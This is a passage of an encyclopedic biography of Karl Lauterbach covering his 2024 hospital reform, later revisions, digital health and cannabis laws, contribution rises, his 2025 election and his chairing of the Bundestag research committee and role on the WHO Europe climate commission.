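The best-founded objection is that the holding payment still depends on past volume, although Lauterbach had promised to free hospitals from the pressure to treat more patients. The Bundesrat criticised this in a resolution, and Bernadette Rümmelin, who heads the association of Catholic hospitals, said the model replaced old perverse incentives with new ones. She wanted payments based on the actual cost of staff, equipment and round-the-clock emergency cover. Such a system would protect small hospitals better, but it would also fund inefficient ones, whose number Lauterbach wanted to reduce.

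Many states objected on principle because hospital planning is their responsibility under the constitution, and the service groups come with federal rules about which hospitals may provide which services. In July 2024 the states formally asked, in the Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Versorgungsqualität im Krankenhaus* (2024), for wording that would have required their consent to the law. They also feared for rural hospitals and considered some of the staffing requirements unrealistic, especially in emergency medicine and children's surgery, where there were already too few specialists.

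The hospitals' most urgent complaint was about money. Gerald Gaß, head of the DKG, said that many were close to insolvency and would get no noticeable relief from the law. He expected emergency care to disappear in some regions before the new structures were in place. The DKG represents the institutions that stand to lose money, so its forecasts should be treated with some caution, but the states shared its worry about the transition years.

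Bavaria's health minister, Judith Gerlach, accused the federal government of planning the hospital reform without knowing its effects, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung's *Gerlach dringt auf deutliche Nachbesserungen bei der Krankenhausreform* (2024). The CDU/CSU complained that the ministry had shown an analysis of the law's effects only to members of the governing parties. The Bundesregierung replied that no such analysis existed. It had built a planning tool that the states could use to simulate travel times and the distribution of holding payments. It argued that it could not predict the effects itself because the states would decide which hospitals received which service groups. This reply is logical, but it also means that the Bundestag voted without knowing how the law would affect individual regions.

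Lauterbach made few concessions on the core of the plan. He preferred no reform to a "watered-down" one, according to Rheinisches Ärzteblatt's *Krankenhausreform* (2024). He argued that patients would get better treatment in specialised hospitals, and the government said that small hospitals would have better prospects where people needed them. At a doctors' conference, he compared the reform to the turn in German defence policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, DW reported.

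### Two votes and a collapsing coalition

The Bundestag passed the hospital reform law on 17 October 2024 by 374 votes to 285, with one abstention. The count comes from WSWS's *German parliament's plan for hospital reform paves the way for closures* (2024), an article on a socialist website that opposed the reform. Three weeks later the FDP left the government, and the coalition lost its majority. If the states had then sent the law to the mediation committee, Lauterbach would probably not have had the votes to get it through the Bundestag again.

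The Bundesrat voted on 22 November. Bavaria's motion to send the law to mediation needed 35 votes. Baden-Württemberg and North Rhine-Westphalia also wanted to renegotiate parts of the law, though they supported its aims. That morning Brandenburg's premier, Dietmar Woidke (SPD), dismissed his Green health minister, Ursula Nonnemacher, apparently to stop her from speaking against mediation. Thuringia's vote was invalid because its representatives contradicted each other. Hesse and, to general surprise, Schleswig-Holstein abstained. Bavaria's motion failed, and the law took effect on 1 January 2025.

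Lauterbach owed this result partly to the law's design. It did not need consent, so abstentions helped him, whereas they would have counted against a law that required a majority in favour. But this approach led to a lasting quarrel with the states, whose cooperation the reform needs at every step.

### What later governments changed

The next coalition, of CDU/CSU and SPD, agreed to revise the hospital reform before most of it had started. Its adjustment law (KHAG) passed the Bundestag on 6 March 2026, and the Bundesrat let it through on 27 March. *Bundestag beschließt KHAG-Kompromiss* (das Krankenhaus, 2026) and *Krankenhausreform* (Korzilius, 2026) describe the changes.

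| | Law of 2024 | After the changes of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Service groups | 65 | 61 |
| Holding payments take full effect | 2029 | 2030 |
| Source of 25 billion euros, half of the transformation fund | Statutory health insurance | Federal special fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality |

The new law also lets states exempt hospitals from the quality requirements for up to six years if patients would otherwise lose necessary care. From 2027, states need the sickness funds' agreement to grant these exemptions. The Greens called the law a black day for health policy, and the university hospitals thought it weakened the original aims. The change to the fund addressed a complaint from the sickness funds, whose members would have paid half the cost of rebuilding a hospital network that the states are supposed to finance.

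The holding payments remained almost unchanged. Gaß complained that this "completely unsuitable" concept from Lauterbach's time had been kept, and Klaus Reinhardt, president of the German Medical Association, expected that it would not work in its present form. But Reinhardt credited the reform with giving Germany its first uniform system of hospital planning. North Rhine-Westphalia, whose planning was the model for the service groups, can keep its own system until the end of 2030, so it will take years to see whether the reform improves treatment.

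Hospital finances soon became the larger problem. In June 2026 the DKG warned of a wave of insolvencies (ntv, *Krankenhausgesellschaft erwartet nach Umsetzung der Reformen Klinik-Pleitewelle*, 2026). On 10 July the Bundestag nevertheless passed a law to stabilise insurance contributions, partly at the hospitals' expense, by 318 votes to 284 with four abstentions (Bundestag, *Endgültiges Ergebnis der Namentlichen Abstimmung Nr. 1*, 2026). From 2028 hospitals will have to bill more repeat admissions for the same main diagnosis as a single case. InEK's managing director, Frank Heimig, expects this to remove 800,000 to a million cases from the accounts (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Heimig warnt vor großem Systemumbau der Krankenhauslandschaft*, 2026).

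By September 2026 Germany had another new health minister, Carsten Linnemann of the CDU. In November a senior official in his ministry conceded that it could not take money from hospitals without changing their documentation duties. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Krankenhäuser* (2026) reported that the ministry was reworking the funding of hospital nursing.

### Patient records and health data

Lauterbach's two digital laws date from March 2024. Germans could already ask their sickness fund for an electronic patient record, but few did. Under one of these laws, the Digital Act, the funds now create a record for every member who does not object. The act also made the electronic prescription the binding standard.

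The second law, on the use of health data, made it easier for researchers to use data from patient records and treatment. It set up a central office where they apply for access. It also allowed sickness funds to search their billing data for health risks and warn members at risk.

The rollout of the patient record began in test regions in January 2025 and went nationwide at the end of April, days before Lauterbach left office. In December 2024, members of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, had shown how outsiders could get into the records, and the authorities had to add safeguards before the nationwide rollout. Doctors have had to fill the records since October 2025. In 2025 several large sickness funds reported that only a few per cent of their members were actively using the record. That share is a poor measure of the record's medical value, since doctors can read a record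 that the patient has never opened. But patients who never look at their record can't correct it or decide who sees what.

### The cannabis law

Since 1 April 2024, adults in Germany have been allowed to carry up to 25 grams of cannabis, keep up to 50 grams at home and grow up to three plants. From July 2024 they could also join non-profit associations that grow cannabis for their members. Lauterbach had originally planned to allow licensed shops as well, but this conflicted with European law. He then split the project into two parts. The second, trial sales in selected regions, never became law.

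The CDU/CSU argued that demand had risen before the associations could meet it, and that organised crime had met it instead. The federal government answered that it was too early to measure effects on organised crime, and that the gang violence the CDU/CSU had cited in North Rhine-Westphalia probably had other causes. It expected the law to relieve the police and courts of many minor cases.

The first official evaluation supported that expectation. In September 2025 a research group led from the University Medical Center Hamburg-Eppendorf reported that recorded cannabis offences had dropped sharply. It found no sudden rise in consumption and a continued slight decline in use among adolescents, which had begun before the law. But the growers' associations supplied so little that they had hardly displaced the illegal market. Because the evaluation covered only a short period after legalisation,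 its findings are better evidence about policing than about health. A further interim report was due by April 2026, and the final one is due by April 2028.

### Rising contributions

When Lauterbach took office, statutory health insurance faced a gap of 17 billion euros. A law of November 2022 closed it with a larger federal subsidy, higher contributions and limits on the income of doctors, hospitals and drug companies. He ruled out cuts in benefits. Costs kept rising, and so did contribution rates, which employers and employees share.

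| Year | Average health insurance rate | Long-term care insurance rate, member with one child |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15.9% | 3.05% |
| 2023 | 16.2% | 3.05%, from July 3.4% |
| 2024 | 16.3% | 3.4% |
| 2025 | 17.1% | 3.6% |

The health insurance figures include the average supplementary rate that the ministry announced for each year, but many funds charged more than that in 2025. On gross pay of 4,000 euros a month, the two contributions together rose from 758 to 828 euros. High earners paid considerably more because the ceiling on income subject to contributions also rose.

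The CDU/CSU wrote in its hundred questions that contributions had risen more under Lauterbach than under any predecessor, and contrasted this with his description of himself as the cheapest health minister for the sickness funds. It gave no figures for earlier ministers, and the comparison depends on whether one counts the total rise or the rise per year in office.

The federal government did not dispute the claim or offer any figures. It said that Lauterbach had made his remarks before the FDP left the government, when he could still expect further reforms to pass. It argued that the reforms together would help to stabilise the insurance system's finances in the long run, and it called the increases moderate. This defence is partly convincing, because hospital reforms cost money at first and can save it only later. But his tenure was still expensive for the people who paid contributions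 between 2022 and 2025. The coalition had also promised to use taxes to cover some of the sickness funds' costs, but never did.

### The handover

After the coalition broke up in November 2024, Lauterbach ran the ministry for another six months in a government without a majority. Several of his projects stopped, including plans for a new federal institute for public health and a law to reduce paperwork in medicine. He had also announced a reform of long-term care financing, but the government instead raised the contribution rate by regulation, which secured funding only for 2025.

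The SPD remained in government after the February 2025 election as the junior partner of the CDU/CSU, but the health ministry went to the CDU. Lauterbach handed it over to Nina Warken on 6 May 2025.

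## Chair of the Bundestag's research committee since May 2025

Lauterbach was still health minister when Germany voted on 23 February 2025. He won Leverkusen – Cologne IV for the sixth time in a row, but by a much smaller margin than in 2021. The state's official results, wahlergebnisse.nrw's *Endgültiges Ergebnis*, give these figures:

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lauterbach, constituency vote | 69,662 (45.6%) | 53,574 (32.7%) |
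| CDU candidate, constituency vote | 31,197 (20.4%) | 41,855 (25.6%) |
| SPD, party vote | 44,586 (29.1%) | 34,871 (21.2%) |
| CDU, party vote | 33,246 (21.7%) | 40,450 (24.6%) |

His lead over the CDU candidate shrank from 38,465 votes to 11,719, but he held the seat even though the SPD came second to the CDU in the constituency's party vote. He received 18,703 more votes than the SPD's list, and most of these must have come from people who gave their party vote to another party. The Green candidate received about 12,000 fewer votes than the Green list in 2021 and about 5,300 fewer in 2025. Green voters therefore probably helped Lauterbach less in 2025, although the totals can't show how individuals split their votes.

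### How the SPD came to fill the chair

On 21 May 2025, two weeks after he handed over the health ministry, Lauterbach became chair of the research committee. The Bundestag's parliamentary groups, including those in opposition, share committee chairs in proportion to their size unless they agree otherwise, under a motion from the CDU/CSU and SPD, *Bestimmung des Verfahrens für die Berechnung der Stellenanteile der Fraktionen* (2025).

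The calculation uses the Sainte-Laguë/Schepers method. It divides each group's seats by 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, and the chairs go to the highest results. The Bundestag has 24 standing committees, so the seats that the parties won in 2025 lead to this distribution:

| Group | Seats won | Exact share of 24 chairs | Chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 208 | 7.9 | 8 |
| AfD | 152 | 5.8 | 6 |
| SPD | 120 | 4.6 | 5 |
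| Greens | 85 | 3.2 | 3 |
| The Left | 64 | 2.4 | 2 |

The SPD only just qualified for its fifth chair, with a quotient of 26.7 (120 divided by 4.5) against 25.6 (64 divided by 2.5) for the Left's claim to a third.

The method settles how many committee chairs a group can fill, but not which ones. The groups can agree on that in the Council of Elders, where the Bundestag's president meets their representatives, or they can pick committees in turn. Accounts of 2025 differ slightly. *Die Mitglieder im neuen Gesundheitsausschuss* (das Krankenhaus, 2025) attributes the SPD's right to fill the health committee's chair to an agreement in the Council of Elders. *Bericht des Ausschusses für Wahlprüfung, Immunität und Geschäftsordnung zur Auslegung der Geschäftsordnung* (Karaahmetoğlu, 2025) deals with a dispute over the picking procedure. Both can be right if the groups agreed to take turns.

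A parliamentary group has the right to propose a chair, but the committee's members can reject its candidate. In the environment committee, which also met for the first time on 21 May, 24 of 37 members voted for the Left's Lorenz Gösta Beutin, three voted against and ten abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Protokoll der 1. Sitzung* (2025). The AfD's candidates failed in all six committees where it had the right to propose a chair.

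The SPD did not send Lauterbach to the health committee, as the medical news site DocCheck noted. The party chose Tanja Machalet, an economist, to chair it. Lauterbach was therefore not on the committee when it examined the new coalition's changes to his hospital reform.

### What the committee does

The research committee is medium-sized, with 30 members. The finance and budget committees have 42 members each and the sports committee has 14, according to the Bundestag's *Einsetzung von Ausschüssen* (2025). The research committee deals with research funding, space, and technologies such as artificial intelligence, quantum technology and supercomputing. Its counterpart in government is the Federal Ministry of Research, Technology and Space under Dorothee Bär of the CSU.

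The committee also oversees the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB). Technology assessment means studying the likely benefits, risks and side effects of a technology before parliament decides on it. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs TAB, which supplies the Bundestag with analyses and expert reports, according to the Bundestag's *Ausschuss für Forschung, Technologie, Raumfahrt und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2025).

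Parliamentary groups and committees suggest subjects, and the research committee decides which ones TAB will study. TAB's staff then review the research, often with help from outside experts, and set out options for parliament. The committee discusses the finished study and accepts it for publication. TAB cannot tell the Bundestag what to do, but it gives members technical advice that does not come from a ministry or a lobby group. In June 2026, the committee's agenda included a short TAB study of "digital twins" of cities, which are computer models that planners can use to test how changes such as a new park would affect summer heat.

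### What the chair can and cannot do

As chair, Lauterbach prepares and convenes the committee's sittings, signs the agenda and leads the discussion, including at public hearings. He has one vote, like every other member. He can influence what the committee spends time on, but he needs the other parliamentary groups' cooperation because each can propose subjects and experts.

The Bundestag's *Mitteilung* (2026) lists a typical agenda, for 10 June 2026. The committee met behind closed doors to discuss government reports on defence research, nuclear fusion, large research facilities and the reform of student grants. Each parliamentary group had named a member to follow each subject. Only the federal auditors' annual report had a deadline for a vote. The budget committee was in charge of that report, and the research committee was one of six others that could submit an opinion.

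Lauterbach has much less power as committee chair than he had as a minister. Bär's ministry designs funding programmes and awards grants, while the full Bundestag passes laws and the budget. The committee can recommend changes to the bills it receives, and the Bundestag often adopts them because the coalition has a majority in both. The committee can also take up a subject on its own initiative, but it cannot order the ministry to act.

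### Three subjects before the committee

On 12 November 2025 the committee held a public discussion with five experts from the space sector, named in the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2025). The CDU/CSU proposed the astronaut Alexander Gerst and Daniel Neuenschwander, both of the European Astronaut Centre, and Marco Fuchs of the German aerospace industry association. The SPD proposed Anke Pagels-Kerp of the German Aerospace Center, and the Greens proposed Eva-Maria Aicher of Hensoldt, a maker of defence electronics.

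The timing mattered because ministers from the European Space Agency's member states met in Bremen two weeks later to set its budget. The five experts knew the field well, but all worked for organisations with an interest in higher space spending. The discussion informed members and did not end in a decision.

The **Hightech Agenda** is the government's programme for promoting key technologies, among them fusion and climate-neutral energy. The committee took up the government's report on it on its own initiative on 10 September 2025, according to the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 6. Sitzung* (2025). On 25 March 2026 Bär came to discuss the programme's progress. The day before, Lauterbach had signed a notice, the Bundestag's *1. Änderungsmitteilung* (2026), that opened this part of the sitting to the public. Such a session lets members question a minister in front of an audience, one of the few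 ways a committee can apply pressure. But the committee had no bill before it, so it could not change the programme that day.

The committee held two public hearings in April 2026. Most of the experts at the first, on 15 April, came from research institutes and industry, and most of those at the second, on 22 April, came from universities and other scientific institutions. The table combines the Bundestag's lists of experts for the two hearings, both titled *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2026). The lists do not give the hearings' subjects.

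| Proposed by | 15 April | 22 April |
|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | Jens Katzek, network of the eastern German car industry; Gregor Wrobel, Zuse association of industrial research institutes | Kerstin Burck, head of administration at the University of Mainz; Franziska Hornig, Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences |
| SPD | Dieter Bathen, Johannes Rau research association | Christopher Baum, Berlin Institute of Health at the Charité |
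| Greens | Martin Keller, Helmholtz Association | Christina Reinhardt, former head of a university administration |
| The Left | Andreas Keller, education union GEW | Andreas Keller, education union GEW |

The parliamentary groups choose the experts, so the chair cannot fill a hearing with people who share his views. Lauterbach's SPD proposed only one of the five guests each time. These hearings inform members' later decisions, and the committee does not vote at them.

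### Recommendations on applying medical research

In early November 2026 Lauterbach told a conference in Berlin that the committee was working on comprehensive recommendations for "translation", which means turning research findings into treatments that patients can get. This is closer to his earlier career than most of the committee's work. As health minister, he oversaw the allocation of about 150 million euros for research into the care of patients with long-term effects of infections, according to *Prof (MD) Karl Lauterbach*, a speaker profile for a conference on ME/CFS, a chronic illness that often follows an infection.

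He argued that German basic research was among the best in the world but reached patients too slowly. As Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Lauterbach* (2026) reported, he named three obstacles:

- **Venture capital:** Start-ups in Germany struggle to find investors who will risk money on an unproven treatment, and sums on the American scale are hardly possible.
- **Approval of medicines:** The European Medicines Agency (EMA) does good work, in his view, but is often much slower than its American counterpart, the FDA.
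- **Study designs:** In many fields, the European Union is less willing than the FDA to accept new kinds of clinical study.

The committee could do little about any of these alone. Better conditions for investors depend largely on tax and financial law, which other committees handle. The EMA works under European law, so Germany would have to persuade other EU countries to change the agency's procedures. The study designs involve a trade-off, because a smaller or shorter trial can bring a drug to patients earlier but leaves more doubt about its benefits and side effects. Lauterbach knows this problem well from his institute in Cologne, which had spent years looking for treatments whose benefits were doubtful.

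There was no sign of published recommendations by early December 2026. Lauterbach's remarks are the only account of what the committee was preparing, and the other groups may have different priorities. He has also commented publicly on artificial intelligence while chair.

### The WHO Europe commission on climate and health

In 2025 Lauterbach also became one of the 11 commissioners of the Pan-European Commission on Climate and Health, an advisory body that the European office of the World Health Organization (WHO) launched in Reykjavík on 11 June. Hans Kluge, the WHO's regional director for Europe, convened the commission, and Katrín Jakobsdóttir, a former prime minister of Iceland, chairs it.

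His membership seems to conflict with the commission's rules. According to the WHO's *Pan-European Commission on Climate and Health*, commissioners were not to hold political office during their appointment, to protect the commission's independence. Lauterbach was already a member of the Bundestag and had chaired the research committee for three weeks when the commission started work. The WHO may have meant only government posts. But another commissioner, Sulton Rahimzoda, headed Tajikistan's state committee on investment, so the WHO does not seem to have applied even this narrower rule strictly.

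The commission consulted 47 politicians, scientists, practitioners and representatives of civil society. It met in London in February 2026 to settle its recommendations and published them in Geneva on 17 May, shortly before the WHO's annual assembly. The Pan-European Commission on Climate and Health's *Call to Action* contains 17 recommendations in four areas:

- **Security:** The WHO should declare climate change a public health emergency of international concern, and heads of government should put it on the agenda of their national security councils.
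- **Health systems:** Medical training should cover climate change, and countries should agree on common environmental standards for what hospitals and other health services buy.
- **Cities and regions:** Local networks should test and spread projects that work, and the WHO should track their progress.
- **Money and regulation:** Governments should reform subsidies, tighten air quality standards and measure progress by more than economic output.

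The proposal to declare an emergency is the most far-reaching and the hardest to carry out. WHO's *Climate change is a health crisis* (2026) acknowledges that the international rules for such declarations were written for epidemics, which begin and end. The commission sees this as a reason to change the rules. Critics could reply that an emergency without a foreseeable end would make later declarations seem less urgent.

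None of the recommendations is binding. The commissioners signed them jointly, so readers cannot tell which ones Lauterbach shaped. The commission has also published an open letter, reports on its hearings, summaries of the evidence and a list of possible measures for tracking what governments do.

### Still chair at the end of 2026

Sassmannshausen (2026) reported in *Germany Declines To Nominate Candidate For Upcoming WHO Director-General Election* that Lauterbach had been mentioned as a possible candidate for WHO Director-General, though people in Berlin had considered Helge Braun, a former head of the Chancellery, the likely nominee. On 4 September 2026 the Foreign Office confirmed, without giving reasons, that Germany would not nominate anyone. Kluge, who had brought Lauterbach onto the climate commission, was one of the four official candidates at that point.

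Deutsches Ärzteblatt still described Lauterbach as chair of the research committee on 9 November, and no change of post was known by early December. Some articles from 2026 still mistakenly call him health minister.
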